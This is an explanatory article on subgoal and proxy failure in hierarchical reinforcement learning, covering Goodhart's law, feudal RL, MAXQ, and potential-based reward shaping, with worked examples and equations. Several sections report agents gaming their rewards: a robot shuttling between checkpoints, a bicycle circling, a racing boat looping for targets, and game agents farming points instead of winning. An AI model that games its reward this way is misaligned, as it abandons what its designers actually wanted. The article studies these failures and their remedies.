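# When subgoals stop serving the goal: proxy failure in hierarchical agents

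## What it means for a subgoal to decouple from the true objective

A subgoal is an intermediate state or result that an agent pursues because reaching it should help achieve a later goal. A chess program may aim to control the centre because that tends to win games, and a robot carrying a parcel across a building may aim for the next doorway. Designers of artificial agents rely heavily on subgoals because an agent learns very slowly, or not at all, when final success is the only feedback on a long task. But a subgoal can decouple from the true objective, which is the result the designer wanted. This happens when the agent keeps getting better at reaching the subgoal while that result stops improving or gets worse.

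### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, describes a task in steps. At each step the agent is in a state. For a delivery robot, that might be its position in a corridor and the direction it faces. The agent takes an action, say one step forward, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number and often zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Adding up the rewards from some moment onwards gives the return, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their survey of agents with several levels, write in a form equivalent to

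$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a task with a fixed number of steps, one can add the rewards without discounting them. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward, which can differ greatly from the state's reward. A doorway halfway to the destination may carry no reward and still have a high value, because an agent standing there is close to a delivery.

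A robot that gets its only reward after hundreds of steps has little to learn from. It may never find the reward by acting at random, and if it does, the reward doesn't show which steps mattered. Hierarchical reinforcement learning deals with this by splitting the agent into a manager, which periodically looks at the state and picks a subgoal, and a worker, which picks the actions. In the early version known as feudal reinforcement learning, which *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) summarises, the worker earns 1 when the current state equals the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The manager learns from the environment's reward for the task. Recent agents keep this division of labour. In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent for text-based environments, training tunes the manager to reach the ultimate goal as often as possible, while an "employee" pursues its current subgoal.

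Klissarov and colleagues give several reasons for using subgoals despite the added complexity. Nearby subgoals break exploration into manageable stages. When a run fails, the fault is easier to find in one segment of the task than among hundreds of actions. A learned skill, such as opening doors, can be reused in other tasks. But an agent that can only combine existing skills may be unable to express the best policy. For example, a standard door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. A decomposition that fits the task badly can also slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have found without one.

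Such losses can occur even when every subgoal is still roughly aligned with the true objective. Decoupling is a different fault that starts with the worker's reward, which is internal to the agent. In the feudal scheme, this reward doesn't depend at all on whether the subgoal was worth reaching.

### Proxies, means and ends

A reward for reaching a subgoal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that the agent optimises in place of the true objective. The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In a standard example, a city paid rat catchers for each rat tail they handed in (University of Bonn, 2023). Soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably spared so that they could breed, and some catchers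 set up rat farms.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives some mundane reasons why people don't just choose a better measure. The people who build a measure have limited time and resources, and they usually need it before the long-term outcome has happened. Journal editors, for example, have to decide whether to accept a study before they know whether it will replicate. Subgoals have the same problem on a shorter timescale, because the worker collects its reward at the doorway, before anyone knows whether the parcel will arrive.

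A proxy can remain useful under optimisation pressure, as the University of Bonn's account of Goodhart's law points out, and evidence from reinforcement learning supports this. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked with small simulated worlds (grids, cliff edges, trees, randomly generated transitions). They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get proxies at varying distances from it. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true return. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell. They call the effect common but not universal, which seems right, though the percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled and does not estimate how often a deployed system would fail this way. Goodhart's law also describes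 only the outcome, which at least four different mechanisms can produce.

With subgoals, we also need to distinguish an instrumental goal, which someone wants as a means to something else, from a terminal goal, which they want for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes. The assistant can't tell from this one choice why she made it. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes the taste and wants to stay healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

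A subgoal is by definition a means to another goal, but once it has its own reward, nothing in the training process marks it as one. The reward for reaching the doorway counts toward the return in the same way as the reward for delivering the parcel.

### An intervention test

To tell whether a subgoal has decoupled, we need to ask whether the true return would rise if we made the agent achieve more of the subgoal. Watching the agent is not enough to answer this. Early in training, robots that reach more checkpoints will probably deliver more parcels too, since both come from moving down the corridor instead of into the walls. But we can't infer from that correlation what would happen if a robot reached more checkpoints than it does now.

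Write *K* for the amount of the subgoal that the agent achieves and *G* for the true return. The test looks at the difference

$$\Delta(k) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \mathrm{do}(K = k+1)] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \mathrm{do}(K = k)]$$

where "do", a notation from causal inference, marks a quantity that someone sets, as opposed to one that they happen to observe. If the difference is positive, the subgoal still serves the true objective at that point. If it is zero or negative, the subgoal has decoupled. The answer can change with *k*, so a subgoal may be sound up to some amount and useless or harmful beyond it. It also depends on how the agent obtains the extra unit. One more rat tail from one more dead sewer rat helps the city, and one more from a farmed rat does not. The test therefore has to assume the means that the agent would actually use.

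Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, use a formal relative of this test to decide which subgoals an agent should explore. Their small example is a craftsman who needs wood and stone to build a pickaxe and earns a reward only for the pickaxe. They treat achieving a subgoal as an intervention, and define the expected causal effect of a set of subgoals *A* on the final goal as

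$$\mathbb{E}[X_n \mid \mathrm{do}(X_A = 1), \mathrm{do}(X_B = 0)] - \mathbb{E}[X_n \mid \mathrm{do}(X_A = 0), \mathrm{do}(X_B = 0)]$$

Here *X*ₙ is 1 if the agent has the final goal a fixed number of steps later, and *B* is a second set of subgoals, switched off in both cases. If *B* contains stone, wood has no effect on the pickaxe, even though the craftsman needs wood to make one. A useful subgoal can therefore score zero because another required subgoal is switched off. The main analysis also assumes that a subgoal is either achieved or not, and that once achieved it stays achieved. This suits tools and skills, but the measure only captures whether the first piece of wood helps. It would miss an agent that keeps collecting wood for the rest of the game.

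A subgoal can also fail because the worker cannot reach it, which is a separate problem from decoupling. Khorasani and colleagues separate the two by calling a subgoal controllable when the agent's policy achieves it before time runs out with probability at least 1 − ε, for a small ε chosen in advance. *S3* (2026), a method for choosing steadier subgoals, addresses the same problem by steering the manager towards subgoals with predictable outcomes and away from those the current worker cannot reach consistently, even though they may well be valuable.

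A task may fail because the worker cannot reach a good subgoal or because the subgoal has decoupled from the true objective. These faults look the same from outside but need different remedies. A worker that cannot reach a good subgoal needs more training, or a nearer subgoal to start with. If the subgoal has decoupled, more training makes the worker more efficient at reaching a subgoal that does not help.

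### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot can take up to 100 steps. Delivering its parcel takes 20 steps, earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run of the task). To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 1 each time the robot reaches a checkpoint. The route has four checkpoints, which a robot walking straight to the destination passes at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. The robot chooses its moves from its position and heading alone, so it cannot take into account how many steps remain.

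Walking straight there earns 10 for the delivery and 4 for the checkpoints, 14 in all. The robot can instead turn round at the second checkpoint, go back to the first, and keep walking between the two. It then arrives at a checkpoint every 4 steps for the whole 100 steps, which makes 25 arrivals and a return of 25. Because it never makes the delivery, the designer's true return, which is 10 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, drops from 10 to 0, while the return used in training rises from 14 to 25.

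How small would the checkpoint reward have to be to prevent this? If each arrival pays *c*, delivering earns 10 + 4*c* and shuttling earns 25*c*. Shuttling wins when

$$25c > 10 + 4c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > \tfrac{10}{21} \approx 0.48.$$

The robot earns more by delivering when each checkpoint pays 0.4 (11.6 against 10), but more by shuttling when each pays 0.5 (12.5 against 12). Sizing such rewards by eye is risky because half a point looks harmless next to a reward of 10. *S3* aims for an internal reward strong enough to guide learning but too weak to override the environment's own reward. In this corridor the threshold is 0.48, and it would change if the episode were longer or the checkpoints were closer together.

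The intervention test gives different results at different points. If a robot has stalled at the second checkpoint, making it reach the third brings it closer to a delivery. But after four arrivals, it can get a fifth only by turning back. A robot without a clock that turns back once will do so every time it returns to that spot, so it never delivers the parcel. More optimisation can therefore make the result worse. A half-trained robot that mostly walks forward delivers its parcel, but longer training gives it time to discover the higher-scoring loop and stop delivering.

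The exact threshold depends on the robot being unable to count its steps. A robot that could count them would do better than either of these plans by shuttling for most of the episode and delivering on step 100, for 24 checkpoint arrivals and a total reward of 34. Any positive checkpoint reward makes that delay worthwhile, but the robot would abandon the delivery altogether only if the checkpoint reward exceeded 10. Whether a very late delivery counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted.

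The loop is attractive because the robot can revisit checkpoints as often as it likes but can make the delivery only once. Marklund and colleagues identify a similar combination as the dangerous one, in which the agent can reach a highly rewarded end only rarely but can keep returning to a useful, unrewarding means. Rewarding each checkpoint only once would fix this robot, because the straight route would then collect every available checkpoint reward as well as the 10 for the delivery. A theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress, identifies a wider class of added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.

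### Where the fault can enter

In the corridor example, the designer made the mistake by rewarding arrivals. Marklund and colleagues note that people who write reward functions by hand commonly reward means as well as ends, because frequent rewards produce useful behaviour sooner.

A learned component can introduce the same fault even if nobody specified it. It might be a neural network that proposes subgoals, like the manager in *SCOPE*, or a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices which outcomes to reward. People often choose a situation because of what they expect to follow from it, as Alice may have done with the vegetables. A reward model that treats such choices as evidence of immediate reward will reward the agent for promising situations as if they were finished results.

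Finally, a trained agent may come to value the subgoal for itself even when every reward is correct. Suppose a robot earns 10 for a delivery and nothing for checkpoints, and is trained only in buildings where the checkpoints happen to mark the route. Heading for the next checkpoint works well there. In a new building where the checkpoints are down a side corridor, the robot may walk competently to the wrong place, even though a line-by-line check of the reward function would find no error.

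All three robots could stand beside the same checkpoint, so we can't tell the cause from the behaviour alone. The hand-written reward needs a different number or rule. The learned component needs checking against the true objective, which is harder because someone has to measure that objective independently. The last robot needs training conditions in which following checkpoints and delivering parcels sometimes require different actions.

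### What a hierarchy adds

All of this can happen to an agent with a single level, but splitting the agent into levels makes it worse in a few ways. The first is that the lower levels have little information about the true objective. A worker that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a doorway gets the same reward whether the parcel is due behind that door or on another floor, so even a very capable worker has no signal from which to learn the difference.

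Some designs tie lower-level rewards more closely to the task. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system with a manager, sub-managers and workers. The manager learns from the external rewards that the workers collect. Each sub-manager's reward comes from the manager's advantage function, which estimates how much better a particular goal turns out than the manager's usual choice would. Each worker's reward likewise comes from its sub-manager's advantage function. Workers therefore receive more reward for following goals that seem to help, which is better than rewarding them only for reaching a goal. They still have no direct access to the environment's signals, so their rewards are only as good as the estimates from the levels above.

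A manager also learns which subgoals work well with its current worker, but the worker keeps changing. If the worker learns a shortcut to the same doorway but leaves the robot facing the wrong way or with a flat battery, the manager's earlier experience with that subgoal is out of date. Klissarov and colleagues list non-stationarity, which means learning in conditions that keep changing, among the field's open challenges. *SCOPE* reduces the problem by training its manager with a worker that has already been trained, but this only helps while that worker stays the same.

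Finally, proxies can stand in for other proxies. A worker's reward may approximate a sub-manager's estimate, which approximates a manager's estimate, which approximates what the designer wanted. In the simplest linear case, where each measure depends only on the one directly above it and correlates with it at 0.9, the worker's reward correlates with the true objective at 0.9³, or about 0.73. Optimising the worker's reward can lower that correlation further.

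## Early task hierarchies and locally optimal subtasks, 1992–2000

A hierarchy makes exploration easier and skills reusable. It also shortens the path along which information about a final reward travels back to the decisions that led to it. Dietterich points out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that the length of this path determines how long learning takes. A taxi may need many moves to fetch a passenger and drive them to their destination, but the upper level has only two steps, "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger".

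Planning researchers already knew that hierarchies could exponentially reduce the computation needed to find a good plan. During the 1990s, several groups tried to achieve similar reductions in reinforcement learning. They then had to ask whether an agent performs well overall when each of its parts does its own job as well as possible.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their agent on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it, and only the lowest level acts in the world. They tested the agent in a maze on a square grid, dividing the grid into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on down to small blocks. A mid-level manager has five commands: move to the next block north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the current block. It learns which command to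 give using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state.

In feudal reinforcement learning, a worker earns its reward only by reaching its subgoal, a rule Dayan and Hinton called "reward hiding". If a manager orders its worker east and the worker instead goes north and finds the goal, the worker gets no reward.

Rewarding a worker for following even bad orders helps early in training, when the manager has learned nothing and gives many of them. If the worker were rewarded only for final results, it would receive almost no reward at this stage and learn almost nothing. Rewarding obedience means it can learn to go east on command before the agent has ever found the goal, so the skill is ready when the manager learns where to send it. Managers update their estimates only after moves that the levels below made by following orders. Otherwise,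 a manager might credit an order with a success that came from ignoring it.

A worker cannot correct a bad order. Some orders are impossible, such as finding the goal in a block that doesn't contain it, so Dayan and Hinton added a time-out. Because a worker has to learn to carry out every task its manager might set, including useless ones, they expected the scheme to suit environments in which the tasks change.

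Their other rule, information hiding, limits the information available to each level. A manager observes the agent's position only as precisely as its own commands require, and a worker isn't told what task its manager received from above. Each level then has far fewer situations to learn about. But a worker that isn't told the larger task can sometimes miss a shortcut that its manager's order doesn't allow. The manager's coarse view can do more harm, because two squares in the same block may lie on opposite sides of a wall. The same order might then take two moves from one square and twenty from the other, and the manager can't tell which square the agent is in. Dayan and Hinton warn that missing detail of this kind can make a problem insoluble.

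In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal agent started out slower than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and searches in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster, since a manager could send it straight to a distant part of the maze. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the agent was slow to stop searching the old spot, but its workers could still navigate the maze, and it then explored efficiently. They did little to tune either method, so the experiment is better evidence that the scheme works than of the size of its advantage.

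The trained agent also made some poor moves. At one square it went north when south was better, which Dayan and Hinton attributed to how they had divided the maze. They did not explain the error further, but their design makes it possible, because a worker told to go south can comply by entering either of two blocks, and its reward doesn't favour the one that better suits the rest of the journey.

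### How MAXQ divides a task

Dietterich's MAXQ method makes this kind of error precise enough to analyse. His running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four squares where passengers start or finish their trips. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down a passenger in the wrong place.

The designer begins by drawing a task graph, which shows which subtasks can call which others. The whole job, Root, can call Get and Put. Get can call Navigate or the single action Pickup, Put can call Navigate or Putdown, and Navigate can call the four moves. Each subtask works like a subroutine in a computer program, in that it runs until it ends and then hands control back to its parent. For each one the designer specifies:

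- the states in which the subtask ends;
- the actions and other subtasks it may use;
- a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end, usually 0 for the intended endings and a negative number for the rest.

A pseudo-reward specifies how desirable an ending is for a given subtask. The agent receives it only when the subtask ends, unlike the rewards that other designers give for progress along the way.

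MAXQ then splits the value of a decision into two parts. If subtask *i* is in state *s* and calls action or subtask *a*, the expected return until *i* ends is

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

where *V* is the expected reward while *a* runs and *C*, the completion function, is the expected reward for finishing *i* afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one square from its passenger, and the trip to the destination will take seven moves. Driving north to the passenger costs 1 and completes Navigate. Completing Get then takes a pickup, which costs another 1. Completing Root takes seven moves and a putdown and earns the 20, for a net 12. The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10, which is also what one gets by subtracting the ten actions from the reward of 20.

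None of these figures includes a pseudo-reward. If Get received a bonus for each pickup and included it in the value it reported, Root's value for picking up passengers would be too high. Dietterich calls such values contaminated, and avoids the problem by learning two completion functions. The subtask chooses its actions using the function that includes the pseudo-reward, while the value passed to the parent comes from the function that excludes it. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016) applies the same arrangement to another class of decision problems.

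The delivery robot that shuttled between checkpoints had no such protection, because its checkpoint and delivery rewards were added together. MAXQ keeps the rewards for reaching subgoals separate from the reward for the overall task, so subgoals count only as means. But each subtask still chooses its actions by its own standard, and this alone can lose the agent much of the reward it could have earned.

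### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A hierarchy rules out some policies. For example, a taxi in the middle of the Navigate subtask cannot pick anyone up. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward among the policies the hierarchy permits.

MAXQ aims lower. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask does as well as possible given the policies of the subtasks below it, where "well" means the environment's reward plus the subtask's own pseudo-reward. The definition places no requirement on what happens after the subtask ends. The expected returns therefore satisfy

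$$V^{\text{recursive}} \le V^{\text{hierarchical}} \le V^{*}$$

where *V*\* belongs to the best policy of any kind. Dietterich proves that his learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates. The proof gives no limit on how far that policy falls short of the other two.

### The maze with two exits

Dietterich shows the gap with a robot that must get from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. Each move earns a reward of -1. The wall between the rooms has an upper and a lower door, and the goal is 2 moves beyond the upper door but 6 beyond the lower one. The designer defines an Exit subtask, which ends when the robot leaves the left room, and a GotoGoal subtask. Leaving by either door earns a pseudo-reward of 0.

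Suppose the robot starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper. The lower door is better for Exit, which then takes 2 moves instead of 4. But the whole journey takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves through the lower door and 4 + 2 = 6 through the upper. Both subtasks are performed optimally, yet the robot's return is 2 points lower than it could have been. Root may learn quite accurately that leaving the room leads to a return of −8, but it cannot improve that return because it can only get the robot out by calling Exit.

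A faster exit is worse here under the intervention test for decoupling, because training the robot to exit in 2 moves instead of 4 would lengthen its whole journey from 6 moves to 8.

The designer can fix this by giving each door a pseudo-reward equal to the return that follows from it, −2 for the upper and −6 for the lower. The total is then −4 − 2 = −6 through the upper door and −2 − 6 = −8 through the lower, so Exit chooses the upper door. If the designer swaps the two pseudo-rewards, Exit also chooses the wrong door from squares where it chose correctly without pseudo-rewards. The table adds a second starting square, 2 moves from the upper door and 4 from the lower, and gives the return for the whole journey.

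| Pseudo-reward (upper, lower) | Start nearer the lower exit | Start nearer the upper exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | lower door, −8 | upper door, −4 |
| −2, −6 | upper door, −6 | upper door, −4 |
| −6, −2 | lower door, −8 | lower door, −10 |

Only the difference between the two pseudo-rewards matters. Exit takes the upper door when that door's advantage in pseudo-reward exceeds the number of extra moves needed to reach it, so from the first square any advantage above 2 is enough. The designer can therefore get the numbers slightly wrong without changing which door Exit takes. Dietterich didn't try to estimate the pseudo-rewards in his experiments. He gave 0 to the endings he wanted and a large penalty, such as −100, to the others, and he reports that this worked very well.

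Deciding which endings should count as success was harder. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer counts the right-hand subtask as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, since leaving was the right ending for the other room. From most squares a door is now nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it, leaves the left room again, and repeats this forever, even though every subtask succeeds. Dietterich had a similar problem when he built a hierarchy for a larger maze that Ron Parr and Stuart Russell had designed. Unless he required the subtask for leaving a hallway to end at a different intersection, the agent would learn to take one step back to where it had started, because that was the easiest way out of the hallway.

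According to Dietterich, earlier researchers missed the problem of recursive optimality because each of their subtasks could end in only one state, and the problem doesn't arise in such subtasks.

### Why accept the weaker standard?

Parr and Russell's method finds the best policy that its hierarchy permits. Dietterich chose a weaker criterion, recursive optimality, because an agent can learn a recursively optimal subtask without regard to its context and then reuse it.

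If the goal in the two-room maze moves to the mirror-image position near the lower door, the returns beyond the doors become −6 and −2. The pseudo-rewards in the last row of the table, which were harmful for the original goal, are now correct, and the repaired ones are wrong. With pseudo-rewards of 0 at both doors, Exit isn't optimal for either goal, but it is usable for both and doesn't require the goal's location. A hierarchically optimal Exit would require that location and, in general, the full state of the world.

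Much of the memory MAXQ saves comes from letting subtasks ignore irrelevant detail. If every taxi subtask tracks the full state, MAXQ has to store 14,000 values, compared with 3,000 for an agent with no hierarchy. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of the 14,000. But the best route to a target depends only on the taxi's square and the target, so Navigate needs only 400 values (25 squares × 4 targets × 4 moves).

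An automatic repair involves the same trade-off. Dietterich discusses a 1995 method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that guesses the value of each exit, solves the task, replaces the guesses with the values found, and repeats. It has to solve the hierarchy many times, which isn't always quicker than solving the original task directly. He suggests updating the pseudo-rewards during learning instead. But if a subtask ignores part of the state, it can only learn an average value for each exit. If the goal is near each door half the time, and the robot uses the doors equally often in both cases, each exit averages (−2 − 6)/2 = −4. The pseudo-rewards are equal again, so the robot goes back to choosing the nearest door.

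Dietterich admits that recursively optimal policies "may be much worse" than hierarchically optimal ones. On Parr and Russell's maze, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than ordinary Q-learning, even though the task had almost no irrelevant detail to ignore. But Dietterich also wrote a policy by hand that took context into account, and judged it surely better than the best recursively optimal one. He advised starting with context-free subtasks and relaxing them where necessary, which seems sensible if someone can notice the loss in performance.

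### Perfect skills and half the reward

Another remedy for the maze is to replace Exit with two subtasks, "leave by the upper door" and "leave by the lower door". Dietterich allows for this when he suggests giving the agent several copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards. Each copy remains reusable, and the parent task, which has access to the goal's location, learns which one to call.

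Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents of this type in worlds made of clusters of states, like rooms, with exits between them. The upper level picks an exit and the lower level goes there. In one family of tasks, the agent must get through a branching tree of depth *W* before it can collect any reward. They prove that, on at least one distribution of these tasks, an agent without the hierarchy loses more reward while learning than an agent that has it, by a factor that grows like 2^(*W*/2). For a depth of 20, this is about a thousand, ignoring constants. The comparison excludes the learning needed to acquire the hierarchy beforehand.

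But the same paper contains an example in which the agent reaches every subgoal perfectly and still earns only about half of what it could. An episode lasts about *H* steps. A room has a left exit and a right exit, each *H*/2 steps from the start, and reaching either one early earns roughly one point for each remaining step. A shortcut takes the agent to one of the two exits at random within two steps.

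The best policy takes the shortcut, since both exits are good, and earns nearly *H*. The hierarchical agent has to commit to one exit. If its subgoal is the left exit, the shortcut fails about half the time, so it walks instead. Walking always takes exactly *H*/2 steps and earns about *H*/2. With *H* = 100, the hierarchical agent earns about 50 points, compared with about 98 for the best policy.

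The worker already reaches whichever exit the manager chooses without fail, so more training would not help it. The manager cannot do any better either, because both of its options are worth *H*/2. Even the hierarchically optimal policy earns only *H*/2 here, so the whole loss comes from the set of available subgoals. The agent needs a subgoal that counts either exit as a success, which is how the designer defined Exit in Dietterich's maze. That definition was too loose for the maze, where the two doors led to different returns. Here the two exits are equally good, so subgoals that each require a particular exit are too strict.

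Chua and colleagues show the same loss with a chain of exits and an action that reaches the nearest exit only half the time. A flexible agent that misses the first exit tries the next, and earns nearly *H*. The hierarchical agent has committed to the first exit, so after a miss it travels to the end of the chain, returns to the start and tries again, and earns only *H*/2. Letting the manager choose again after a miss would solve this, but would not help in the room with the shortcut, where the manager has no good subgoal to switch to. Both examples depend on chance. Chua and colleagues prove that committing to exits loses no reward when every move inside a cluster is deterministic and the task otherwise fits the hierarchy.

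## Rewarding progress and the shaping theorem, 1998–2016

MAXQ keeps a subtask's pseudo-reward out of the overall task's value. In reward shaping, a term taken from animal training in behavioural psychology, designers instead add rewards for progress directly to the task's reward. This can help an agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't, but it can also create loops like the delivery robot's.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

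Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent needed no reward for progress to learn to balance. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that controlled the handlebars and shifted its weight, with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. The longest of its first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and the agent took about 500 attempts on average to learn to balance.

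A penalty for falling works because an untrained agent falls almost at once, but a reward for reaching a distant goal helps much less because the agent rarely gets there. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, but didn't penalise it for moving away again. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

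Suppose the reward is 1 per metre of approach and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres takes the bicycle 100 metres towards the goal and 100 metres back. Each lap earns 100 because moving away from the goal carries no penalty. After ten laps, the agent has earned as much progress reward as it would by riding to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

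A penalty of 1 for each metre of retreat removes the incentive to repeat this loop, because a full lap then earns nothing. A penalty on every move may not be enough to prevent such loops. In Klassen's simplified version, each ordinary move loses 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and moving towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 overall and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1, and an agent with unlimited time can collect more than 100 by repeating them and never reaching the goal. If moving back also loses an extra 3, the two steps together earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as they would without any bonus.

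### A boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

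OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. OpenAI proposed three remedies: imitating human players, collecting human feedback on the agent's behaviour, and inferring a suitable reward from many similar games. Inferring the reward from other games could introduce new mistakes. For example, an agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it was dangerous. The post reports no test of these remedies on the boat.

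The loop keeps earning reward only because the targets reappear. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that one has to examine a reward together with its environment. They also describe a case from the game StarCraft II, in which designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some units could regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off.

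A small version of the boat race shows that a reward may barely distinguish looping from the intended behaviour. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the boat moves around a square track with four arrow tiles that point clockwise. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), each step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow tile from the correct side adds 3. A lap takes eight steps and alternates between arrow tiles and corners, so the boat's net rewards alternate between 2 and −1. Stepping on and off a single tile produces the same sequence. Both plans earn 100 over 200 steps, but a hidden score that counts clockwise moves and subtracts anticlockwise ones stays at zero for the boat that goes back and forth.

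No learning algorithm can distinguish these plans by their rewards, whatever discount factor the designer chooses. *Traversing the solution space* reports that agents trained on this reward find the loop on their own.

### Sutton and Barto's advice

One response is to stop rewarding progress. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not subgoals. A reader's summary of the passage, *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, gives their example of a chess agent that receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the agent were also rewarded for taking pieces, it might learn to take them even if it loses the game. Knowledge about how to win should go elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial value estimates.

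Sutton and Barto's advice avoids the loop, but the agent must reach informative endings often enough to learn from them. Every game of backgammon has a winner, and Randløv reports that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon agent came close to expert strength after playing itself more than a million times. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning with it. Dharna and colleagues note that agents do this too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone. Designers commonly use the game score instead, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

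### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

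Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping reward is the change in potential. An agent that returns to its starting state therefore gains no net shaping reward, just as a walker who returns to the starting point on a hillside has climbed exactly as far as they have descended. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the agent earns 1 for each metre it approaches and loses 1 for each metre it retreats, as in the repaired bicycle reward.

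The theorem says that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards over the first three moves:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]$$

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(*s*₂). After they cancel, γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. The same thing happens over any number of moves *T*:

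$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

This is a telescoping sum, in which everything between the two ends disappears. If the task continues forever, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential to zero at the end. In both cases, the shaped return *G*′ is

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

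The agent's choices can't affect Φ(*s*₀), because the agent is already in its starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given state by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. A policy that falls 1 point short of the best return before shaping still falls 1 point short afterwards.

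### In what sense is this form necessary?

Other rewards can also be harmless in particular tasks. In the delivery robot's corridor, for example, a reward of 0.4 for each arrival at a checkpoint left direct delivery as the better plan. That reward isn't a difference in potential, because a round trip earns 0.8 but returns the robot to where it started. If we lengthen the episode from 100 steps to 120, shuttling earns 30 × 0.4 = 12, more than the 11.6 for delivery.

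Ng and colleagues prove that the potential form is necessary unless the designer assumes something more about the task. For any other added reward, there is some set of rules and true rewards under which adding it makes the agent's best policy worse. A designer who knows the corridor, the episode length and the robot's limitations might safely use a different reward, but a guarantee for every possible environment requires the potential form.

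Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for tasks without discounting. The extra rewards around every closed loop must sum to zero, so every route between two states earns the same total extra reward. We can then set one state's potential to zero and define any other state's potential as the extra reward earned on the way there.

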